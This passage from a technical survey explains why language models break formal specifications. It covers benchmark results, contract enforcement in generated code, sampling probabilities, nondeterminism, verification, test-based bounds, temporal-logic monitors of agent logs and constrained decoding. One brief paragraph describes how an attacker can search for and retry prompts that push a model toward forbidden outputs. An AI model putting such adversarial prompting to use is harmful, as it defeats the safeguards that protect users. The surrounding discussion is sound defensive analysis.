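In the second experiment, models received their own answers back to check and revise. This raised compliance by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus.

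The third experiment allowed five attempts and counted a success if any of them passed. If attempts were independent, a model with probability $p$ of passing once would pass at least once in five with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

For $p = 1/3$ this is 87%, a gain of about 53 points. The largest observed gains were 22 to 24 points, because a model that fails a prompt once is likely to fail it again. Self-correction and retries moved the 50% threshold by at most one or two constraints. Retries help only if a checker can identify the passing answer.

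Models can also leave out content when they obey a constraint. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven models simple bans, such as no commas or no use of the word "the". The models obeyed most of the bans over 90% of the time, but their answers became 14% to 48% less comprehensive. In a sample from three of the models, the constrained answers kept only half of the factual claims in the unconstrained ones. A compliance rate alone would not show such a loss. Letting the models write freely first and then rewrite under the ban restored much of the lost length. The models were small or old, so newer ones may lose less.

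### When constraints contradict each other

The test also included 444 prompts whose constraints provably could not all hold at once. No response passed any of them, which helps confirm that the checkers don't accept responses that break a constraint.

Some constraints conflicted directly, such as avoiding the letter "e" while including the word "telephone". In conflicts of this kind, models included the required word in at least 73% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in at most 7%. When a prompt banned digits but also required numbers written as digits, models obeyed the ban 84% to 91% of the time and almost never met the requirement. Vasileva suggests that leaving something out is easier for models than including it, but the letter conflicts showed the opposite. Many of these comparisons also rest on only a few prompts.

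When constraints conflict, a model's learned tendencies determine which ones it follows, and it may drop the one that matters most to the engineer. Checking a specification for consistency prevents this, because a solver can find the contradiction before any model receives the prompt.

### Other tests and newer models

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested much longer lists of rules. With 80 rules, almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one, however the researchers presented the rules. Even a model that followed each rule 94% of the time would satisfy all 80 in less than 1% of its answers if failures were independent. In other conditions, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%.

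*ComplexIF* (2026) tested 14 models in conversations that build up constraints over several turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of the machine-checked tasks. In Vasileva's test, it had used the answer tags in only 47% of its responses. The average model completed 25.1% of the ComplexIF tasks and met 37.5% of individual constraints. Rankings vary between tests. On IFBench, a successor to IFEval, Ai2 lists GPT-5.5 at 75.9% and Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus is generally much stronger than the other two Claude models.

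Newer models seem to cope better with long specifications. *LIFT* (2026) tests models on documents in which each section has its own constraints. It kept the number of constraints in a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document in steps. Each step lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 5.5%, but GPT-5.5's by only 1.5%, Claude Opus 4.8's by 0.4% and Kimi K3's by almost nothing.

So the tendency of constraints to make each other harder to follow may be fading, but the multiplication rule still applies to the remaining failures. On constraints about code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while the three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. A model that met each of four independent constraints 80% of the time would meet all four only 41% of the time.

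### Contracts in generated code

Models omit ordinary contract checks from code, as well as breaking artificial constraints such as letter bans and palindromes. In *ContractEval*, first released as PACT, Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated programs reject inputs that violate their preconditions. Most coding benchmarks use only valid inputs, so they never test this. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) make a similar criticism of tests for larger programs, which reward working code even if it lacks the required architecture or database.

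ContractEval has 364 short Python tasks. A language model translated each precondition into logic, and a solver then searched for inputs that broke chosen preconditions while meeting the others. For a function that takes a list of digit strings, one such input might be a list containing "abc". The team kept an input only if the reference program ran normally on it without the precondition checks and rejected it with them, so that an unrelated crash would not count as enforcing the contract.

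Five open models of about 12 to 15 billion parameters wrote the programs:

| Prompt | Programs correct on valid inputs | Invalid inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 75–82% | 0% |
| Task and contract in English | 71–75% | 23–41% |
| The same, with examples of invalid inputs | 70–73% | 49–53% |

The first prompt did not ask for the checks, which makes the 0% less striking. The second row is the relevant one here because its prompt included the contract, and the programs still accepted or mishandled most of the inputs that the contract ruled out. The figures are percentages of inputs, so the share of programs that enforce a whole contract is probably lower.

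The benchmark also counts a rejected input only if the program raises the expected error. In one task, the prompt required a non-empty string and a string of length one. A model wrote checks for both lengths but none for the types. If the program were given the number 2.0 instead of a string, it would still stop, because Python can't compute the length of a number, but the error would not be the one the benchmark counts.

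Asking the models to reason before answering usually lowered both scores, and for the two Phi-4 models it reduced them to between 0% and 4%. Lim, Hahn and colleagues conclude that such prompting is unsuitable for this task. But they limited output to 2,048 tokens, so long reasoning may have left no room for the program, as it did for some models in Vasileva's test.

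## Why sampling leaves some chance of a violation

A language model that samples its output can produce any string of tokens, including those that a specification forbids. Prompting and training can make violations extremely rare, but the software has to delete tokens or round their probabilities to zero to rule violations out.

### Every string has a positive probability

Softmax divides each token's exponential, $e^{z_i/T}$, by the sum over the vocabulary. An exponential is positive for every finite score, however negative, so the probability is positive too. The formula also limits how small it can be. If the vocabulary has $K$ tokens and token $i$ scores $g$ below the top token, no term in the sum exceeds the top token's term, and therefore

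$$p_i \ge \frac{e^{-g/T}}{K}$$

With 50,000 tokens, a temperature of 1 and a gap of 20, the probability is at least 4 in 100 trillion.

The probability of a whole output is the product of finitely many positive token probabilities, so it is also positive, and every string within the output limit can occur. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ strings of 20 tokens. If even one possible string violates the specification, the acceptance rate is below 1.

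This holds for every prompt, even for a rule that the training data never breaks. There are usually several ways to split a word into tokens, such as "bad" or "b" followed by "ad", but a tokenizer normally uses one standard split. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models still give every non-standard split a nonzero, though typically small, probability.

### Rounding and deletion

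Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a positive number that is too small becomes zero. In the common 32-bit format, *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) puts the cutoff for softmax at a gap of $149 \ln 2 \approx 103.28$ between a token's score and the highest one. *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) gives about 92.19 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Most software first subtracts the highest score from every score to prevent overflow, but small terms can still become zero.

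These gaps are measured after dividing by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.01, a score gap of 1.04 is enough. In the withdrawal example, where 80, 100 and 120 score 4, 3 and 2, the overdraft of 120 has a probability of exactly zero. But if 80 and 120 swap scores, the permitted withdrawal of 80 has a probability of zero instead.

The random draw can lose precision as well. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) studied models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing from left to right. Their samplers added random noise to each token's log-probability and picked the token with the highest total. With 32-bit numbers, the largest noise values were cut off, so the draws no longer followed the stated probabilities. *GRAFT* (2026) found no visible effect like this in the standard sampling function of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Over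 400,000 draws, unlikely tokens appeared 99.3% as often as they should have, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point. That is reassuring for ordinary sampling, but it is weak evidence about the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-million token would appear only 0.4 times on average in that many draws.

Software can also delete a token deliberately by setting its score to minus infinity before the draw, as constrained decoding does. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation describes a related control that lets developers add a number between −100 and 100 to a token's score, where −100 "should result in a ban". Mathematically, −100 is only a very large penalty, which multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, a number 32-bit arithmetic can still represent. In practice, nobody would ever see the difference between this and deleting the token. The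 ban also covers a token rather than a word, so a model can still spell the word with other tokens.

### Why fine-tuning doesn't remove a sequence

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a specification that forbids the token "bad". An engineer could sample many outputs from a model, discard those that contain "bad", and fine-tune the model on the rest. The new model would use the token less often. But fine-tuning only changes the weights that produce the token scores. The scores stay finite, so softmax still gives "bad" a positive probability, and any sequence that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible.

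The training signal against "bad" also weakens as the token becomes less probable. At a training position where another token is correct, the standard loss pushes down the score of "bad" in proportion to its current probability, so the push is 10,000 times weaker at one in a million than at one in a hundred.

Kim and colleagues apply the argument to PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-reward outputs more likely, and DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Such training often aims for high reward without moving far from the original model. If $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$ and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away, the ideal result is

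$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A finite reward can shrink a positive probability but can't make it zero.

The reduction can still be very large. Suppose a model violates a specification in 10% of outputs, compliant outputs earn a reward of 1, violations earn 0, and $\beta = 0.1$. The odds of a violation fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, and the rate drops from 10% to about 5 in a million. Real training only approximates this ideal, partly because reinforcement learning can penalise only the violations that it samples. At 5 in a million, a batch of 100,000 outputs has a 61% chance of containing none. (The same paper also proves a limit on how closely any model can match the compliant distribution, which a later section covers.)

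### How small chances accumulate

Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the specification, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one violation in a response of 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%$$

A service that generates a million such responses would produce, on average, about 1,000 with a violation. The table shows the same calculation for other rates and for the 100,000 tokens an agent might generate on a long task.

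| Chance per token | Violating responses per million, 1,000 tokens each | Violating responses per million, 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95,200 | 999,955 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 95,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1,000 |

The assumption that earlier tokens make no difference is unrealistic, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If violations cluster, fewer responses contain one, as with the constraints in the previous section. At an average rate of one violation per million tokens, a million responses of 1,000 tokens each contain about 1,000 violations. If a model that uses a banned word once tends to use it ten times in the same response, those violations occur in about 100 responses.

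Dependence can also make the estimate too low if an engineer measures the rate only where the text so far is ordinary. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being odd but permitted, and an odd token gives the rest of the response a 5% chance of a violation. About 9.5% of responses would contain an odd token, which would add nearly 0.5 percentage points to the original 0.1%.

Hydari and Iqbal describe how agents amplify such differences. One different token can change a tool call, which then returns different data, and that data enters the context for every later step. In their example, a few tokens determine whether a database query selects only active customers or pending ones too.

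### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but models still broke most of the longer specifications in Vasileva's test, which was designed for it.

Greedy decoding always takes the top-scoring choice, so its compliance rate on any single decision is either 0% or 100%. Suppose an account holds 100, and the bank's assistant chooses 120 with probability 40% and 80, 90 and 100 with probability 20% each. Sampling complies 60% of the time, while greedy decoding always picks 120, which exceeds the balance. If the assistant instead chose 80 with probability 40% and three forbidden amounts with probability 20% each, greedy decoding would raise compliance from 40% to 100%. The effect of greedy decoding on compliance therefore depends on how often the top-scoring choice complies.

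The option is also disappearing from some commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any non-default temperature and the settings for truncated sampling. Anthropic also tells developers to omit these settings for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Truncated sampling

Truncated sampling deletes improbable tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The deleted tokens have zero probability, so truncation can exclude some violations. But it selects tokens by probability alone, without checking them against the specification.

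A toy customer-support agent from Hydari and Iqbal has four possible actions, which they treat as single tokens. Suppose a specification requires the agent to look up an order before escalating a case, and the agent has not yet looked it up. The last column shows nucleus sampling with $p = 0.8$:

| Action | Ordinary sampling | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 63.7% | 75.9% |
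| Escalate the case | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Ask for clarification | 14.2% | 0% |
| Deny the request | 1.9% | 0% |

Truncation raises the chance of a violation from 20.2% to 24.1% because it deletes two permitted actions and keeps the forbidden one. If the specification instead forbade only denying the request, the same truncation would reduce that chance to zero.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that truncation can guarantee something, although it isn't compliance. They compare a model's probabilities with the true distribution of the next token in human text. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of a true probability by more than $\delta$. Then a token that never occurs in human text at that position can get a probability of at most

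$$1 - e^{-\delta}$$

The other tokens have a combined true probability of 1, so the model must give them at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for the impossible token. Discarding every token at or below this threshold leaves only tokens that people might actually write.

This explains why truncated text tends to read better, but people can write many things that a specification forbids, such as a request to withdraw 120. The threshold is also 9.5% even for $\delta = 0.1$, which is high enough to remove many good tokens. Finlayson and colleagues observe that if a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can discard the bad token and keep the good one. They propose a more selective method that uses the structure of the model's output layer, but it is also designed to produce plausible text.

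### Fixed seeds and repeatable output

Most software draws tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. To choose a token, the software can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities and see which piece the next number falls in. In the original withdrawal example at temperature 1, the piece for 80 runs from 0 to 0.665, the piece for 100 from 0.665 to 0.910, and the piece for 120 from 0.910 to 1. If a seed produces 0.95 at this point, the software chooses 120, which overdraws the account, every time the run is replayed with that seed.

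A fixed seed helps an engineer reproduce a failure and test a repair. But a successful run tests only one draw for one prompt, and changing a word of the prompt changes the token probabilities.

Commercial services may not offer repeatability either. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting and warns in its documentation that "determinism is not guaranteed". Even greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers, can give different answers to the same prompt. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in September 2025.

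The underlying cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order varies because servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that many engineers were mostly wrong, for language models, to blame a graphics processor's cores finishing at unpredictable times, since the same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row.

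A large Qwen model, prompted 1,000 times at temperature 0 with "Tell me about Richard Feynman", gave 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The two options had nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical difference was enough to reverse their order. If a specification had forbidden "New York City", the model would have violated it at that point in 0.8% of runs, even at temperature 0.

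When the routines added numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, these routines raised the time for 1,000 responses from 26 to 42 seconds. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) avoids slowing every request by generating text with the usual fast routines, then checking it and redoing any part that differs from the repeatable result. Output can also differ between types and numbers of graphics processors. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this by fixing the order of additions across devices.

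All of this makes a model more predictable. But if the forbidden option scores slightly higher than the permitted one, greedy decoding will choose it every time, whereas sampling would choose it only some of the time.

### The comparison with hardware faults

One objection is that nobody needs a probability of exactly zero. Verified programs run on physical computers, whose memory occasionally flips a bit, and the proof of a program like seL4 assumes that the hardware works correctly. If engineers accept that risk, they could also accept a model whose violations are equally rare.

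The objection is right in principle. At the probability of $4 \times 10^{-44}$ left by the earlier score penalty, even $10^{30}$ tokens would almost certainly contain no violation. The softmax argument shows only that a probability is positive, not that it is large enough to matter. The failures in the previous two sections, where models break a specification in 20% or 80% of outputs, happen mainly because the models give forbidden tokens high scores, not because softmax leaves every token a tiny probability.

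It is hard to show that a model's violation rate is small enough. Anyone who can run the model can see the probability of a forbidden token at one position, but there are far too many possible texts to check them all. Finding the overall rate therefore requires testing or proof, which the next section discusses.

The rate also depends on the input. Suppose the chance of a violation per token is 1 in 100 million for ordinary requests but 1 in 1,000 for unusual ones, which make up one request in every thousand. The average is still about one in a million. If each response is 1,000 tokens long, 10,000 ordinary test requests would produce no violations about 90% of the time, yet each unusual request would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Hardware faults can also depend on conditions such as temperature and age, but they rarely depend on the wording of a request.

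An adversary can look for the unusual requests. Adding an amount $c$ to a token's score at temperature 1 multiplies its odds by $e^c$. A prompt that raises a forbidden token's score by 14 relative to the others therefore takes its probability from one in a million to about 55%. An attacker who finds a prompt with only a 0.1% chance of success can send it 1,000 times and succeed at least once with a probability of 63%. (Attackers can provoke some hardware faults too, for instance by reading the same memory cells very rapidly, but this usually requires running code on the machine.)

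The comparison with hardware is a reason to put the check for the bank's assistant outside the model. Code that tests $a \le b$ before each withdrawal can fail through a bug or a memory error, but a customer can't make it fail by rephrasing the request. OpenAI similarly advises developers to validate the arguments of tool calls in their own code before running the function.

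## Proving or measuring a model's compliance directly

A language model is a program, a long but fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so in principle someone could prove that it meets a specification. So far, researchers have done this only for small models and narrow properties. For larger models, they can bound the probability of a violation on a single prompt, or estimate the violation rate by testing.

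### What neural-network verification proves

A test checks one input at a time, whereas verification covers every input in a defined region. For a network $f$, a region $R$ and a property $\varphi$, the verifier tries to prove

$$\text{for all } x \in R:\quad \varphi(f(x)) = 1$$

The usual property to verify is robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the answer. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, verify models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. The original label must keep the highest score for every input in which the embeddings of chosen words (the lists of numbers that represent them) move by at most a distance $\epsilon$.

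The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the calculation with a range. If $x$ lies between 1 and 2, then $2x - 3$ lies between −1 and 1. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, narrows this to between 0 and 1. The verifier continues layer by layer until it has a range for each label's score. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, the property holds throughout the region.

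The ranges a verifier computes are often too wide. Suppose an internal value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, a permitted token scores $3h$ and a forbidden token scores $2h$. The ranges are 3 to 6 and 2 to 4, which overlap, so the verifier can't rule out a violation. But the permitted token always scores higher, because the gap is $3h - 2h = h$, which is at least 1. The verifier raises a false alarm because it computes each range separately and doesn't track that both scores depend on the same $h$.

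Better methods bound each value by a linear formula in earlier values, which preserves such connections. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two uncertain numbers, $q$ and $k$. If $q$ is at least $q_L$ and $k$ is at most $k_U$, then $(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0$, and expanding the product gives

$$qk \le k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U$$

The right-hand side is linear, so the verifier can carry it into the next layer. Liu and colleagues tighten this bound by combining it with a second one built from the opposite ends of the two ranges.

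An exact method avoids false alarms but can be very slow. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks and proved that verifying them is NP-complete, which means every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so 300 of them have $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A particular network may still have a quick proof, and the solver handled networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, that were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse.

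### How large a model can be

Liu and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that verifying transformers, the design behind most language models, was still "at a very early stage". Their largest model was TinyBERT, a small text classifier. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied verification to GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and report that nobody had verified a model of that size from input to output before. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, their method certified 41.1% of cases, although a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 90.9% might be certifiable. Each case took about 45 minutes.

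Those multi-layer results aren't quite proofs. The method approximates several layers with a linear function and has to bound the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a guaranteed bound, but in practice they estimated the error by sampling points in the region and, for GPT-2, doubled the error they found. Sampling can miss the point with the largest error, though a search over 450 cases found no counterexample.

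The regions were also tiny, with a radius of 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so each region contained no real text except the original. A certificate of this kind for "withdraw 80" would not apply to "withdraw 81".

### Why specifications about text are harder

Embeddings vary continuously, but a prompt consists of whole tokens, and changing even one token is a large jump in embedding space. A region must therefore be large to include other words, and larger regions are harder to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) show the effect of size in *Vertex-Softmax*, where they verified small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. As the permitted change to each pixel grew from 0.02 to 0.03 and then 0.05, the share of images they could certify fell from 92% to 78% and then 26%.

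Checking every prompt separately is impractical. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that only queries the model may have to try nearly all of them, because a single bad prompt could be anywhere. They propose approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a finite number of states that existing tools can analyse. But their construction covers a one-layer transformer and needs the model's output on every pair of strings up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of at most two tokens, that is about $6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs.

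A classifier also runs once per input, whereas a language model runs once for every token it writes. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at each step, a verifier must follow over a million branches after 20 steps. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) addresses generation over several steps, using a logic for statements about the probability of sequences of events. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, address long inputs. Their certificates cover any number of altered copies of a repeated passage. However, the certificates apply only to small models that compress what they read into a fixed-size memory, and only to the label the model gives a document.

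Some requirements also concern meaning, such as "the summary must be accurate", and have no complete formal definition. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) goes too far, at least for many of the specifications discussed here, in remarking that if people could formalise correctness, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". The rule $a \le b$ takes one line of code, yet the bank still wants a model that can talk to customers.

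### Bounding violations for a single prompt

Verification becomes more practical if the prompt stays fixed and only the output varies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible outputs as a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. The verifier always explores the most probable unfinished branch. The total probability of the compliant responses found so far is a lower bound on the probability that a response complies, and one minus the total probability of the violations found so far is an upper bound.

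In the original withdrawal example, 80 has a probability of 66.5%, 100 has 24.5% and 120 has 9.0%. Checking 80 shows that the acceptance rate is between 66.5% and 100%. Checking 100 raises the lower bound to 91.0%, and checking 120 lowers the upper bound to 91.0% too. These bounds are certain because the verifier reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

The method worked on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. It took about two minutes per prompt on the longer tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B with 300 adversarial prompts and a specification that forbids certain insecure code patterns. They proved that 155 of the prompts had more than a 10% chance of a violation and that 25 had at most a 10% chance. They could prove neither for the other 120.

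To prove a limit of one in a million rather than 10%, the verifier would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. In the tests for toxic language, the average gap between the bounds was roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the model. The gap tends to grow with longer responses because the probability spreads over more branches. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use a related search to find harmful outputs, but the search gives only a lower bound on harm, so it can't show that a model is safe.

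Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that reason before answering. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer still had a proven violation risk above 10% in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. The test used only ten prompts per task, but it supports the earlier point that nothing forces a model's answer to agree with its reasoning.

### Proofs based on how a model works

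A verifier can also use an explanation of the model's internals to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tries this on one-layer transformers that read several numbers and output the largest. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each number added to the input multiplies the work by 64.

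Suppose an engineer discovers that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. Attention in a one-layer model compares tokens in pairs, so the engineer can prove a minimum accuracy by checking about $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ pairs and calculating the worst effect on the output. If the engineer's explanation is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the guaranteed minimum is lower.

Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better allowed shorter proofs. The main obstacle was what they call "structureless errors", small deviations that the explanation leaves out. If there are 100 such deviations of size 0.1 with random signs, they typically add up to about 1. A proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. In larger models, these allowances would accumulate across layers and could make the guarantee useless.

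*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method as a way to grade explanations and lists two later papers that use it, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 has a similar use. Earlier research had identified two attention heads (units that each compute attention separately) as detectors of repeated words. Under very small changes to the embeddings, one head provably kept its focus in all 60 test sentences and the other in only one. Such results help researchers check their understanding of a model, but they are far from proving that it follows a contract.

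### What clean tests can establish

Testing works for a model of any size. If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no violation in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. Even one violation raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

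| Violation rate to rule out | Trials needed with no violations | Trials needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the two numbers in the first row to certify a system that reads long event logs. Each trial is an input of about 262,000 tokens containing roughly 43,700 events, and the trial fails if the system misreads any of them. The paper fixes the number of trials and their random seeds in advance. This matters because the formula is no longer valid if an engineer keeps testing until the result looks good, or repairs the system after a failure and still counts the old trials.

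Three million trials are affordable for short responses. For an agent that generates 100,000 tokens per task, they would require 300 billion tokens.

A bound on the failure rate applies only to the distribution of inputs from which the trials came. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), all 604 attempts to translate requirements into a formal modelling language eventually passed a conformance check. This bounds the failure rate at about 0.5%, but, as the paper acknowledges, only for the mixture of prompts and models tested.

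Finding no violations in tests on English requests doesn't bound the violation rate on requests in other languages. Running the same 100 prompts 30,000 times each could give three million trials without a violation, but almost no evidence about other prompts. Results also depend on sampling settings. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt, they found no harmful ones at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1. A bound based on typical requests also doesn't cover attackers, who look for unusual ones.

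The checker also has to recognise violations. If it catches only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about $6/n$.

### Checking logs against temporal properties

Violations of a temporal property are hard to recognise because the relevant events can be far apart. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) divides the task between a labeler and a monitor. The labeler, which can be a language model, reads each step of a log and records which events occurred. The monitor is an ordinary program that checks the order of events against a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

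After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the log must satisfy. Let $r$ mean "the agent reads account data" and $a$ mean "the customer authenticates". The rule "no reading until authentication" is $\neg r \,\mathcal{U}\, a$, and the monitor rewrites it as

$$a \lor \big(\neg r \land (\neg r \,\mathcal{U}\, a)\big)$$

with the $a$ and the $\neg r$ outside the inner brackets replaced by true or false for the current step. If neither event occurs, the original rule remains. If the customer authenticates, the formula becomes true and the rule is satisfied. If the agent reads the data first, it becomes false, and the monitor reports a violation at that step. For a liveness property such as "every invoice is eventually paid", the monitor never reports a violation, because the payment could always come later. An engineer who wants overdue invoices reported has to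 add a deadline.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts of "satisfied" and "violated" are always right if every event is labelled correctly. In their tests, models labelled 98% to 99% of events correctly in simulated science experiments and 87% to 99% in a cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in a truck-delivery task.

The combination still detected violations more accurately than language models that judged the logs alone. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, used only as the labeler, did better with the monitor than the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty seems to be reasoning about order and timing.

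A separate experiment with artificial logs supports this. The models had to decide whether one event occurred at some point after another. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing as the gap grew. The strongest models tested handled this rule well but were less accurate on a more complex one. Adding the temporal-logic formula to the prompt did not reliably help, which matches the mixed effects of formal contracts in prompts. Newer models may do better, since those tested date from 2025 or earlier, but a monitor with correct labels doesn't make these mistakes at any distance.

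### Predicting violations

Alamdari and colleagues also use the monitor to look ahead. Before each action, their system has the model generate several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments, and runs the monitor on each. The share that contain a violation is an estimate of the risk. If it exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
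- It adds the part of the rule that is still unmet to the prompt.
- It takes the action from a copy of the model that has been told only to obey the rules.

In 40 runs per method, every combination of model and environment had fewer violations with at least one of these interventions, and the agents did about as well at their tasks. But no single intervention was best everywhere, so an engineer would have to test which one suits a given agent. (Blocking forbidden actions outright is the subject of a later section.)

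The estimates are also too coarse for rare violations. Twenty continuations without a violation would only put an upper bound of about 14% on the risk. The continuations contain no new input from outside the model, so the system can't predict a violation that depends on what a tool returns or what a customer says next.

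## Blocking forbidden tokens during generation

Before the model chooses each token, constrained decoding removes every token that can no longer lead to a valid output. This can prevent syntax errors, such as a missing bracket in a data record. But the guarantee covers only finished outputs and only what the constraint can express, and a poorly matched constraint can make the answers worse.

### Computing the mask

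Most systems start from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can describe nested structures such as brackets within brackets. The software compiles the grammar into a lexer and a parser. The lexer moves between a fixed set of states as it reads characters and groups them into terminals, the smallest units of the grammar, such as a number, a comma or a keyword. The parser checks that the terminals arrive in a permitted order. It also has a stack, a list of the structures still open, which determines the closing brackets the text still needs.

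Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a score for every token, as usual.
2. For each token, the software checks whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into a valid output. The results form a mask $m$, with 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for forbidden ones.
3. The software sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, and softmax rescales the probabilities of the rest.
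4. The software picks a token by sampling or greedy decoding, then moves the lexer and parser forward over the new characters.

If $w$ is the text so far and $p(v \mid w)$ is the model's probability for token $v$, the new probability is

$$q(v \mid w) = \frac{m_v\, p(v \mid w)}{\sum_{v'} m_{v'}\, p(v' \mid w)}$$

The mask permits the special token that ends the output only when the text is already complete and valid. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, presented this as a general method for language tasks. It needs no retraining, but it does need access to the model's probabilities at every step. (Rescaling one token at a time also distorts the relative probabilities of whole outputs, which the next section covers.)

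### A token that crosses a boundary

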